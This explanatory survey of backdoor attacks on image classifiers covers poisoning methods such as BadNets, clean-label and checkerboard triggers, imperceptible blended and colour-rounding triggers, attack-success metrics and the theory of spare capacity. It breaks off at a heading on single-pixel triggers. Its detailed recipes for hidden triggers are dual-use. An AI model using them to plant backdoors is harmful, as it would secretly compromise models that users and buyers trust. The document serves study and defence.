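# Backdoor attacks on image classifiers: imperceptible triggers, distributed backdoors and how triggers are recovered

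## What a backdoored image classifier is

A backdoored image classifier is a neural network that labels ordinary images correctly but gives an answer an attacker chose whenever an image contains a particular change, called the trigger. The backdoor is the hidden rule that links the trigger to that answer. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021), researchers first showed in 2017 that an attacker can plant a backdoor by interfering with a network's training. In BadNets, one of the earliest demonstrations, the trigger was a sunflower sticker on a stop sign. The network labeled the sign "speed limit" when the sticker was present but read it correctly otherwise, so a buyer who tested the network on ordinary photographs would have found nothing wrong.

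Early triggers were easy to see. Later attackers made them too faint to notice, computed a new one for each image, or split one trigger among several participants in a joint training run. Defenders learned to search a trained network for hidden triggers.

### Classifiers and the two standard datasets

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, x, and computes a score for each class it knows. The scores usually add up to one, so they can be read as probabilities, and the classifier's answer, f(x), is the class with the highest score. Training sets the network's weights, the adjustable numbers (often millions) that turn pixels into scores. It requires labelled images and a loss, a number that is small when the correct class has a high score. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct class's score, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a score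 of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the total loss over all training images. It computes the loss in the same way whether a label is true or false, and most backdoor attacks depend on this.

Research on backdoor attacks often uses two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Each is a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. LeCun, Cortes and Burges recommend it in *THE MNIST DATABASE* to people who want to try out methods with little data preparation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. They fall into ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The test set has exactly 1,000 images from each class, according to Krizhevsky, one of the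 dataset's makers.

Neither MNIST nor CIFAR-10 looks much like the images a real vision system handles. Yet *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that over 73% of the defences were tested on one of them, against about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers use the small datasets partly because a new method has to be compared with older ones on the same test, and partly to save computing time. A backdoor experiment needs a separate trained network for each attack and each setting of the attack before any defence can be tested, and some detectors learn from thousands of such networks. The roughly 2,800 completed runs in *SoK* took more than 170 days of computing, even though two of its three datasets were small.

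When the same researchers moved to ImageNet-1K, only one of the defences they tested removed the backdoors and kept the classifier accurate. The others left the backdoors working or ruined the classifier's accuracy. A result on CIFAR-10 is therefore good evidence about how an attack or defence works, but rather weak evidence that it will work on larger images.

### The definition, and two numbers that go with it

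Let y be the true class of image x, T the function that applies the trigger, and t the target class, the class to which the attacker wants triggered images to go. A classifier f has a backdoor if, for nearly all images,

f(x) = y and f(T(x)) = t.

T may add the same pattern to every image (a fixed trigger) or compute a new change for each one (a sample-specific trigger). The definition has to limit how much T can change an image. If T could replace the whole picture with a photograph of a frog, every sound classifier would have a "backdoor" to the class frog. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) therefore require that T(x) lie within a small distance of x and that the classifier assign T(x) to the target class with high probability. They leave the choice of distance open. The largest change to any pixel is a natural choice for a trigger that blends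 a faint pattern into the image, but for one that bends the image slightly, they see no distance that is always suitable.

"Nearly all" turns into two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. In the notation of *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026), with P for probability,

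clean accuracy = P[f(x) = y], ASR = P[f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t].

Suppose the target class is frog. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images of other classes. If the attacker adds the trigger to all of them and the model labels 8,730 as frogs, the ASR is 8,730 / 9,000 = 97%. The calculation excludes the 1,000 real frog images because the model should label them as frogs anyway. If it included them, a trigger with no effect would have an ASR close to 10%. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), however, defines ASR over all test images.

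A buyer can learn almost nothing from a classifier's clean accuracy about whether it has a backdoor. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18, a common network of moderate size, on CIFAR-10. The clean version had an accuracy of 94.7%, and nineteen backdoored versions, made with ten different attacks, scored between 93.4% and 95.0%. Several backdoored versions had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, while one attack in one setting reached only 30%, and their accuracy on clean images would not have distinguished them.

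An ASR also needs a point of comparison. A heavy trigger can spoil an image so badly that a clean network misclassifies it too, and some of those errors will land in the target class by accident. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) therefore computes both percentages for the backdoored model and for a matching clean one, on the same triggered images. The difference in ASR is what the backdoor contributes. For a defence, ASR needs to be reported with clean accuracy, because a network that no longer recognises anything also has a very low ASR. Yet in the review by Abad and colleagues, clean accuracy was reported for only about 48% of the defences from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences. ASR was reported for about 65% and 80%, respectively.

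### How a backdoor differs from an adversarial example

Small changes to an image can also mislead a network that nobody has tampered with. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The attacker uses the model's weights, or its outputs on many queries, to search for a change that makes the model assign the image to another class. The change is often too small for a person to see, and the attacker usually repeats the search for each image.

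In a backdoor attack, the attacker does the work before the model is used, by choosing a trigger and getting the model to learn it during training. Afterwards, the attacker only has to apply the trigger to an input. Backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field's terms from the US standards institute NIST.

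To check whether an attacker planted a weakness, a defender can try the same input change on a clean model trained on the same task. If the change misleads that model too, the weakness did not come from the attacker. Some cases are less clear. Guo and colleagues describe attackers who started with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single small change that misleads a clean network on many images, and then trained the victim model to respond to it more reliably. Clean networks also have natural triggers, input changes that work like a trigger although nobody planted them. Without a clean model for comparison, a defender searching for triggers will find these hard to tell from planted ones.

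### Attackers and defenders

The attacker with the least control is a data supplier, who slips altered images into a collection that someone else will train on, for instance by leaving them on the internet for others to gather. The supplier may or may not be able to set the labels, and does not need to know the victim's network. In the *IU* (2026) attack, the attacker knows neither the network's architecture nor its training algorithm, and prepares the triggers on a publicly available classifier instead. When a customer lacks the computing power to train a network and hires someone else to do it, that trainer controls everything, including the data, labels, loss and training code.

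A model publisher who offers finished weights for download may have trained the backdoor into them or edited them directly. Abbasi and colleagues note that networks built on a tampered one can inherit the backdoor. The last possible attacker is a participant who sends a harmful update in federated learning, in which many parties train on their own data and send model updates to a server that combines them.

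Who can see the trigger depends on which of these positions the attacker holds. A data supplier's images go to a trainer who may inspect them, and a truck labelled as a frog is easy to spot even if the trigger is invisible. Guo and colleagues therefore include among the supplier's requirements that poisoned images be indistinguishable from clean ones. An outsourced trainer never has to show the customer the poisoned images, and so needs a faint trigger only when using it.

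The defender's options depend just as much on access. A defender who trains the model can inspect the training images and discard suspicious ones, but one who receives a finished model usually cannot. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed assume a defender with a finished model. In what Guo and colleagues call a white-box setting, this defender has the weights and can inspect and repair the network's inner workings. In a black-box setting, the defender can only submit images and read the outputs. (Abad and colleagues reserve "white-box" for a defender who also has the training data.) In nearly every study, the defender also has some clean images that were not used in training. Methods that recover the trigger from a model typically assume that the defender has the weights and a modest number of these images, but not the training set.

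### Measuring how visible a trigger is

An imperceptible trigger is one that people do not notice when they look at the image. Testing this with people is slow, so most papers instead report a distance between the original image and the triggered one.

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the L-infinity distance between two images is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a CIFAR-10 image, a trigger that turns a black patch of 3 × 3 pixels white changes 27 values by 1, so its L-infinity distance is 1 and its L2 distance is √27, about 5.2. A trigger that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an L-infinity distance of about 0.03 and an L2 distance of about 1.7. Neither distance reflects where the changed pixels are or what shape they make, and L-infinity also doesn't reflect how many pixels change.

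Peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, starts from the mean squared error, MSE, the average of the squared changes. *3S-Attack* (2025) gives the usual formula,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE),

where MAX is the highest possible pixel value. The unit is the decibel, and higher means closer to the original. The patch above comes to about 20.6 decibels and the faint overall change to about 30. For images of one size PSNR is only L2 on another scale, and has the same blind spots.

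The structural similarity index, SSIM, is an attempt to do better. It compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of the two images:

SSIM = (2μμ′ + C₁)(2c + C₂) / ((μ² + μ′² + C₁)(s² + s′² + C₂)).

Here μ and μ′ are the mean pixel values of the two images, s² and s′² their variances, c the covariance between them, and C₁ and C₂ small constants that keep the fraction stable. Identical images score 1. In practice, programs compute SSIM in small windows and average the results, so a conspicuous mark in one corner hardly lowers the score. Many recent papers also report LPIPS, which compares the values that a trained network's inner layers compute from the two images and is lower when the images are more similar.

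Tajalli and colleagues measured all of these on CIFAR-10. Three of the attacks they tested make a useful comparison. BadNets adds a small patch in their tests, Blend mixes a second pattern into the whole picture, and *WaNet* (2021) warps the picture slightly.

| Attack | L-infinity | L2 | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.811 | 2.84 | 25.8 | 0.956 | 0.0044 |
| Blend | 0.191 | 4.92 | 21.0 | 0.784 | 0.0483 |
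| WaNet | 0.173 | 1.42 | 31.5 | 0.978 | 0.0043 |

BadNets is by far the most visible of the three attacks by L-infinity, but Blend is the most visible by every other measure. BadNets and WaNet have nearly the same LPIPS score, even though anyone can see the BadNets patch and few people would notice the WaNet warp.

The figures also depend on which images the researchers measure. Narcissus, another attack in the same comparison, uses a weaker trigger on the training images (an L2 distance of 3.43) than at test time (9.98).

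Pixel distances have long been known to reflect human perception poorly. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight shift or rotation, which people can barely detect but which produces a large distance, while the loss of a few important edges is obvious but produces a small one. In the behavioural experiment of *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), neither pixel distances nor SSIM matched people's judgements of when a difference becomes just noticeable. LPIPS has better support, since *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that it correlated well with how easily people noticed a change. However, that study tested adversarial perturbations, and the near tie between BadNets and WaNet is a reason for caution when applying LPIPS to small patches.

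Human studies test whether people can see the triggers. *WaNet* showed 40 participants 25 photographs of traffic signs and 25 warped copies, after explaining how the attack works. The participants misjudged 28% of the images overall and 38.6% of the warped ones, where guessing would have given 50%. This was about four times the highest rate for earlier attacks, but people who knew what to look for still caught most of the triggers. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) used a different test, in which 20 participants, also briefed beforehand, had to pick the one poisoned image out of five. They failed nearly 80% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

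The results of such tests depend on the images, the briefing and whether people see the original alongside, and a trainer with 50,000 images to check will look less closely than a volunteer with 50. Even if people can't see a trigger, a computer may still be able to detect the attack. Across 76 backdoored models, Tajalli and colleagues found that attacks that changed the image less tended slightly to produce backdoors that stood out more in the network's internal channels, where a defender could look for them (correlation −0.28 within each dataset).

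## How training plants a backdoor without lowering clean accuracy

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning. The attacker picks some training images from outside the target class, adds the trigger to each one, and changes their labels to the target class. The attacker, or an unsuspecting victim, then trains the network in the normal way. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered. Some researchers replace the original images with the altered ones, while others keep both.

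### BadNets

The method comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which starts with a thought experiment. An attacker who could redesign the network would run two networks in parallel, one to classify the image and one to detect the trigger, with a final layer that overrides the first when the second detects the trigger. But the customer usually fixes the architecture, so the attacker has to find weights that make a single network of the customer's design do both jobs.

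Gu and colleagues tried this on MNIST with a small network that misread 0.5% of the test digits when trained on clean data. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and the other was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They had checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor. The single-target attack aimed to make the network read triggered copies of one digit as another, and they tested all 90 possible pairs. The all-to-all attack aimed to make it read every triggered digit as the next one up, so that a triggered 3 became a 4.

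Across the 90 single-target attacks, which used the single pixel, the error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the honest network's, and in some cases it was lower. The backdoored networks failed to give the attacker's chosen answer on at most 0.09% of triggered digits. In the all-to-all attack, the error was 0.48% on clean digits and 0.56% on triggered ones. The all-to-all result is more impressive because the network has to recognise the digit as well as detect the pixel, and then give a different answer from the one it would otherwise give.

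Gu and colleagues then looked at the first layer's filters, the small grids of weights that the network slides across an image to detect local patterns. In the all-to-all networks, some filters appeared to recognise only the trigger. They found no such filters in their traffic-sign networks, perhaps because signs and the stickers on them appear at many sizes and angles. In these networks, three groups of units in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

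The traffic-sign backdoor also survived partial retraining. After Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of the backdoored US-sign network on clean Swedish signs, it classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. When a network without the backdoor was retrained in the same way, the trigger reduced its accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

### Why both parts of the loss can fall together

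Write p(c | x) for the score that the network gives class c on image x. The training loss then splits into two sums, as Guo and colleagues set it out:

L = − Σ log p(y | x) − Σ log p(t | T(x)),

where the first sum runs over the clean images and the second over the poisoned ones. Training only has to reduce the total.

Suppose an attacker takes 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, all from the nine classes other than frog, puts a white patch in the corner of each and labels them "frog". The poisoning rate is 1%. The training set now has 5,500 images labelled "frog", and about one in eleven of them shows something else, but every image with the patch is labelled "frog".

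If the network has learned the ordinary task fairly well but not yet the patch, it might give the correct class a probability of 0.95 on each clean image. The loss is then about 0.05 per image, and the 49,500 clean images contribute about 2,540 to the total. If it gives frog a probability of 0.01 on each of the 500 patched images, the loss is about 4.6 per image, or 2,300 in all. One percent of the images then accounts for nearly half of the loss. With cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the labelled class's raw score (its score before conversion to a probability) is p − 1, where p is the probability given to that class. The slope is −0.05 for a clean image and −0.99 for a patched one, so each patched image pulls on the weights about twenty times as hard.

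Training can reduce the loss on the 500 patched images by making the network respond to the patch. Raising the frog score for every image could also reduce it, but would ruin the answers on some 44,500 clean images of other classes. Memorising the 500 images one by one could work too, but is much harder because it takes many unrelated adjustments. To see how responding to the patch works, let s(x) be 1 if the patch is present and 0 if not, and add a term a · s(x) to the raw score for frog. On a clean image the term is zero for any value of a, so the clean loss doesn't change. On the patched images, raising a from 0 to about 9.2 lifts the probability of frog from 0.01 to 0.99 and cuts their combined loss from 2,300 to about 5. The gradients from all 500 images push a in the same direction, and because the term depends only on the patch, it also works on patched images that the network has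 never seen.

A real network must build s(x) from weights that it also uses for ordinary images, so the two are nearly but not completely separate. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, added 500 relabelled images from a single class to the CIFAR-10 training set, with a single pixel or a small X or L shape as the trigger. In the eight attacks of their main comparison, clean accuracy was between 92.3% and 92.8%, against 92.67% for a network trained on clean data. The backdoored networks classified between 89.8% and 99.9% of triggered test images from the source class as the target class, while a clean network did so for at most about 8%. With 250 added images, the backdoored networks did so for between 74.2% and 99.8%.

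Measurements during training support the idea that triggered images push a network's weights in the same direction. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a second picture blended into the poisoned images. The poisoned images pushed each weight in the same direction much more consistently than the clean images did, especially early in training, and their pushes were also larger. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tested nine attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%. The loss on triggered images fell faster than the loss on clean images for all nine, and for six of them it was almost zero after two passes through the data.

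Networks often learn the backdoor faster than the clean images, but not always. Wu and colleagues found that networks learned the small BadNets patch more slowly than the clean images, although the attack eventually reached a high ASR. They suspect that the random changes training programs routinely make to images to add variety often disrupted such a small patch.

### Spare capacity

The term a · s(x) doesn't lower accuracy on clean images because it uses something that clean images leave unused. Manoj and Blum (2021) turned this observation into a theorem in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They define a learner's memorisation capacity as the largest number of separate sets of inputs, each with zero probability of appearing in ordinary data, that the learner can memorise on top of its real task. A learner can memorise k such sets if, for every way of assigning one of two labels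 to each set, some classifier it could produce gives those labels and still agrees with the true classifier on ordinary data with probability 1.

For a backdoor, the relevant sets consist of triggered images. If the memorisation capacity for these sets is at least one, Manoj and Blum prove that a successful attack exists. If it is zero, no attack can meet their conditions for success. To reach an ASR of at least 1 − ε with probability 1 − δ, the attacker needs a number of poisoned examples on the order of

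(VC + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of points that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. The number of clean examples does not appear in the formula. In this theory, then, a victim cannot dilute the attack by collecting more clean data. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates both results in the same form.

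A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If a pixel is zero in every clean image, as in the dark corner of MNIST images, its weight has no effect on those images, and an attacker can set it to anything. More generally, if the data vary in only s of the d available dimensions, the memorisation capacity is at least d − s when the attacker may add any pattern. When d is large enough compared with s, even a random pattern will usually work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the data look like. By contrast, Manoj and Blum describe linear classifiers whose data fill the whole input space. Any real change to such a classifier alters its answers on some clean inputs, so its memorisation capacity is zero.

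The proof assumes two classes, a learner that minimises its training errors, at least one available classifier that makes no errors, and a trigger that leaves an image's true class unchanged. Image classifiers fit these assumptions only loosely. The formula is also of little use for predicting how many images an attacker needs. For a network with millions of weights, typical estimates of the VC dimension far exceed the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, yet Tran and colleagues planted a backdoor with just 500 poisoned images. The theorem explains why room for a backdoor matters, but experiments are needed to find how fast a network learns a particular trigger and how faint that trigger can be.

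### Poisoning rate, size, position and architecture

In a 2023 study separate from their review of defences, Abad and colleagues trained more than 11,000 backdoored networks to compare these factors. They used a square patch with sides 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's side length, and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 2%. They started from networks already trained on other photographs and kept most layers fixed, which affects how the results should be interpreted.

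Clean accuracy barely changed. On CIFAR-10, it fell by 0.25 to 0.77 percentage points at the highest poisoning rate, depending on the architecture. Raising the poisoning rate generally raised the attack success rate (ASR), but patch size mattered more. In one setting with a 1% poisoning rate, enlarging the patch from 6% to 8% raised a ResNet's ASR from 40% to more than 90%.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the smaller patches worked better in a corner than in the middle, where the attack success rate for most networks stayed around 10%, about what random guessing among ten classes would give. For 8% patches, position made little difference. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and often shows objects off-centre, the middle worked best. Contrast with the background also mattered, and a black patch in the dark corner of an MNIST image did poorly.

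VGG-19 was usually the easiest architecture to backdoor and AlexNet the hardest. When the researchers fixed the same layers as in the other networks, AlexNet had an ASR close to zero, and it began to learn the backdoor only when they let more layers change. Abad and colleagues suggest that larger networks have more capacity for backdoors, in line with Manoj and Blum, but they do not think this fully explains AlexNet's resistance. A single ranking by capacity also does not fit the results of Wu and colleagues, who found VGG-19 particularly vulnerable to the BadNets patch but less vulnerable than the other networks to triggers that vary from image to image.

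The low success rates in the 2023 study were probably due more to the fixed layers than to the small triggers. A network whose early layers cannot change has to detect the patch with the features it already has. The networks in Tran and colleagues' experiments could adjust all their layers, and they learned triggers as small as one pixel.

A higher poisoning rate can also work against the attacker. Wu and colleagues tried rates from 0.1% to 10% and found that the ASR usually rose with the rate in undefended networks. But after a defender briefly retrained the network on clean images, the ASR tended to rise with the rate at first and then drop sharply at the highest rates. In one attack they examined closely, the network poisoned at 5% already classified 99% of the defender's clean images correctly before retraining, so retraining had little to correct and hardly changed the weights. At 10%,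 it classified only 92% correctly, and retraining changed the weights enough to remove much of the backdoor.

### Clean-label poisoning

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged, which avoids obvious mislabelling such as a truck labelled "frog". At test time, the attacker adds the trigger to images of other classes, as in other backdoor attacks.

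This makes it harder to teach the network to respond to the patch. In the CIFAR-10 example above, a patched truck has a loss of 4.6 until the network responds to the patch. A patched frog still looks like a frog, so its loss falls as the network learns what frogs look like, leaving little loss to make the network learn the patch. Some attackers therefore distort the poisoned images first so that the frog is harder to recognise. Others train a substitute network and use it to search for a trigger that the victim will learn easily, which can take hours of computing.

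Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, found a much simpler method. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so a pattern in which neighbours differ as much as possible should stand out statistically from anything in the photograph. Let gᵢ, between −1 and 1, be the pattern's value at pixel i. They look for the pattern that maximises

λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²,

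where the first sum runs over pairs of adjacent pixels, the second over all pixels, and λ and β are positive constants. Each squared difference is largest when one pixel is +1 and its neighbour is −1. A checkerboard of single pixels achieves this for every pair at once, so it is the best pattern whatever the constants. The attacker multiplies it by a small strength, such as 10/255, and adds it to the image. Computing it requires no training images and no substitute network. (The next section deals with faint patterns of this kind.)

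On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues poisoned 20 of the 50,000 training images at this strength and reached an ASR of 95.72%. Clean accuracy was 94.55%, compared with 94.14% for an unpoisoned network. The unpoisoned network assigned only 5.2% of the triggered images to the target class. Poisoning a single image gave an ASR of 74.41%. With the same 20 images and the same limit on pixel changes, none of the older attacks that aim at all classes exceeded an ASR of about 10%. The older attacks were tested under these tight limits rather than at the settings their designers chose, so the gap does not rank the attacks in general.

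The attack's success depended heavily on the pattern. Random black and white noise of the same strength gave an attack success rate of only 4.15%, and a checkerboard with squares two pixels wide gave 33.93%. Success also depended on the victim's architecture. Against ViT-Small, a transformer, the attack reached only 35.77% with 20 poisoned images and 53.58% with 100. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it needed a stronger pattern and 520 poisoned images (40% of the target class) to reach 83.76%.

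The losses of these poisoned images were similar to or higher than those of clean images, without the rapid early drop that *Anti-Backdoor Learning* found in other attacks. A defence that discards images with unusually low loss early in training therefore removed clean images instead, and the ASR was still 97.63% afterwards. Blurring worked better, and a strong enough blur cut the ASR on CIFAR-10 to almost zero because it averages away a pattern that alternates at every pixel. Yang and colleagues then switched to the two-pixel squares and increased the number of poisoned images to 100, which brought the ASR under the same blurring back up to 51–71%.

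## Faint trigger patterns shared by every image

The checkerboard of Yang and colleagues is a fixed trigger made up of many small changes. A network can learn such a pattern even when it is too weak for a person to see, because the network can add up thousands of small changes across the image. How weak the pattern can be depends on the size of the image, on how much the pattern resembles ordinary images, and on how many images the attacker poisons. (A later section covers triggers that the attacker computes separately for each image.)

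### Adding, blending and rounding

An additive trigger is a pattern δ with one number for each pixel value in the image. The attacker computes

T(x) = clip(x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i,

where clip moves any result outside the allowed range back to the nearest end of it. The bound ε limits the L-infinity distance between the clean and the triggered image. With pixel values from 0 to 255, ε = 2 means that no value moves by more than two levels.

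Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a second picture τ into the image instead:

T(x) = (1 − α)x + ατ.

The trigger τ was either a Hello Kitty cartoon or a field of random noise. Blending it into an image x gives x + α(τ − x), where the blend ratio α sets the strength. The change at each pixel therefore depends on the underlying image, even though τ is fixed. At α = 0.1, a pixel value can change by up to 25 levels, which is not especially faint. *Invisible Backdoor Attack Through Singular Value Decomposition* (Chen and Xu, 2024) classes blending as a visible attack. At α = 0.02, the maximum change is about 5 levels.

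A third method needs no pattern at all. Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, reduce the number of colour levels, on the grounds that people are poor at noticing small changes in colour depth. An ordinary image uses 8 bits for each colour value, which gives 256 levels. The attacker keeps only d bits and rounds each value to the nearest remaining level:

T(x) = 255 · round((2ᵈ − 1)x / 255) / (2ᵈ − 1).

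The default is d = 5, which leaves 32 levels about 8.2 apart, so rounding moves a value by at most about 4. The same rule changes each image differently, so this trigger is fixed only in a loose sense.

This example applies each method to four pixel values. The additive pattern is +2, −2, +2, +2. The blend uses α = 0.1 and a second picture with values 255, 0, 128 and 40.

| Original | 12 | 100 | 101 | 254 |
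|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 14 | 98 | 103 | 255 (clipped) |
| Blended | 36 | 90 | 104 | 233 |
| Rounded to 5 bits | 8 | 99 | 99 | 255 |

Rounding can leave visible bands in smooth areas such as sky. To hide them, the attack uses dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error to neighbours not yet processed. In a flat area of 100s, which rounding alone would turn into 99s, dithering turns about one pixel in six into 107 and the rest into 99, so the area still averages 100.

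### Why a network can learn a pattern too weak to see

Suppose the attacker adds or subtracts 2/255 at each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, according to a random sequence of signs sᵢ = ±1. Suppose also that the network contains a linear filter that multiplies each pixel value by the matching sign and adds up the results. On a triggered image the filter gives

Σ sᵢ(xᵢ + εsᵢ) = Σ sᵢxᵢ + εd,

where d is the number of pixel values. Since sᵢ² = 1, every pixel contributes +ε to the second term, whether the attacker made it lighter or darker. The first term is interference from the image itself. The signs have nothing to do with the picture, so its positive and negative parts mostly cancel, and its typical size grows only with √d. If the pixel values, after subtraction of their mean, have a root mean square of 0.25, the interference is about 0.25√d.

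| Image | d | Response to the pattern | Typical interference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 24 | 14 | 1.7 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 1,181 | 97 | 12 |

With a threshold halfway between the two cases, this filter would correctly tell clean images from triggered ones about 67% of the time on MNIST, 81% on CIFAR-10 and practically always on the large image, even though the change to each pixel is the same in all three.

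The example assumes independent signs and ignores clipping. It also assumes a single linear filter that already has the right signs, whereas a real network has many filters and must learn the signs in training. In real images, unlike in noise, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so the image interferes with a checkerboard much less than the formula predicts.

In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) tested a faint trigger on CIFAR-10. They brightened every other pixel, in a chessboard pattern, by about 1.3 levels out of 255 (0.0051 on a scale of 0 to 1). They added this pattern to 1,000 automobile images, labelled them "truck" and put them in the training set alongside the 50,000 clean images. Over 25 trained networks, the average attack success rate (ASR) on automobiles was 97.4%. Clean accuracy was 91.2%,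 against 91.5% without the attack. With 900 poisoned images drawn from all nine non-target classes, the ASR was 99.0%. However, they did not round the triggered images to whole levels, as saving them in an ordinary 8-bit file would.

Two theoretical papers conclude that the most effective trigger shifts the data in the direction in which clean data vary least. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, analysed a two-class problem in which the attacker shifts the data by a constant amount. They showed that this direction is best if the data follow a bell-shaped distribution, and that the square of the shift's L2 size must then grow with the logarithm of the number of training examples. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, any shift along it works, however small. Manoj and Blum's theorem also depends on such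 unused directions. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, proved that the least variable direction is best for a family of linear models, and saw the same tendency in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes.

### A random pattern spread over the image

*Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack very close to the worked example. The attacker draws random values of +m or −m for each colour channel, enlarges each value into a block (4 × 4 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10), mirrors the result from left to right, and adds it to the middle of the image. The blocks are meant to survive blurring, which erases a checkerboard of single pixels, and the mirroring is meant to survive flipping. Generating the pattern requires no training or knowledge of the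 victim's network, though the paper assumes that the attacker trains the network for a customer.

They poisoned 5% of the training images and tried five random patterns on each dataset. On MNIST, with m = 10 levels and a small fully connected network, the ASR was between 95.9% and 98.1%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, with m = 4 and a ResNet-18, the ASR was between 95.3% and 97.6%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.5 to 2.4 points from 89.5%. They computed ASR over all test images, including those already in the target class, which slightly inflates the figures.

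At m = 4, CIFAR-10 images with the pattern had an SSIM of 0.979 and an LPIPS of 0.003, both close to the scores of an unchanged image. The MNIST scores are less certain because the SSIM values in one table, mostly above 0.98, are identical to the paper's figures for traffic signs and are probably a copying error. A separate comparison gives an SSIM of 0.864 and an LPIPS of 0.0006 for MNIST. Nobody tested the pattern on human viewers.

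Their analysis also uses a single matching filter, from which they conclude that the attack works better on higher-resolution images, since a longer pattern can be weaker at each pixel. The growth with √d supports this, but their formula for the smallest workable m is hard to trust. It gives 5.94 for MNIST and 2.94 for CIFAR-10. These values are this low partly because the derivation counts the repeated blocks as making the pattern easier to detect. If pixels are independent, as the derivation assumes, repetition doesn't help in this way, because the variance of the interference also adds up over each block. Without the supposed benefit, the minimums would be about 34 and 17, far above the strengths that worked. The trained networks evidently detected the pattern better than the filter in the analysis could.

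The experiments support the claim about resolution only in part. On 224 × 224 traffic signs, the ASR was 90.7% at m = 2 and 98.6% at m = 3, against 91.3% and 92.1% on CIFAR-10, although the larger images have about fifty times as many values. The results are hard to compare because the traffic-sign training set was small and held only 228 poisoned images, against 2,500 for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the pattern also had no clear advantage over the BadNets patch. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues made that patch 90% transparent, it reached an ASR of 95.7% with better SSIM and LPIPS scores than their own pattern at m = 4, though clean accuracy was slightly lower. On the traffic signs, the dispersed pattern had a higher ASR than the patch and was less visible.

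### Colour rounding in practice

Rounding changes each image differently instead of following a fixed pattern of signs, so a single filter cannot add up the changes. According to Wang, Zhai and Ma, ordinary training struggles to pick up such slight changes, so they alter the training. They generate adversarial examples that push images towards the target class and train the network not to respond to them, so that it learns the rounding instead of some other small change. The attack assumes full control of training, so someone who only supplies data could not carry it out.

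With that control, the ASR was 99.8% on MNIST and 99.9% on CIFAR-10 when the attack targeted a single class for all triggered images. Clean accuracy fell from 99.67% to 99.36% on MNIST and from 94.88% to 94.54% on CIFAR-10. The ASR on CIFAR-10 stayed high with up to 6 bits, where rounding alone changes a value by at most two levels. It dropped at 7 bits, where the limit is one level.

This attack also has better evidence of invisibility than most. In a traffic-sign test designed like the one in the *WaNet* study, people misjudged 50.7% of the rounded images and 48.1% of the clean ones, about what guessing would produce. They misjudged 42.0% of warped images and only 2.3% of blended ones.

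### A change to a single pixel

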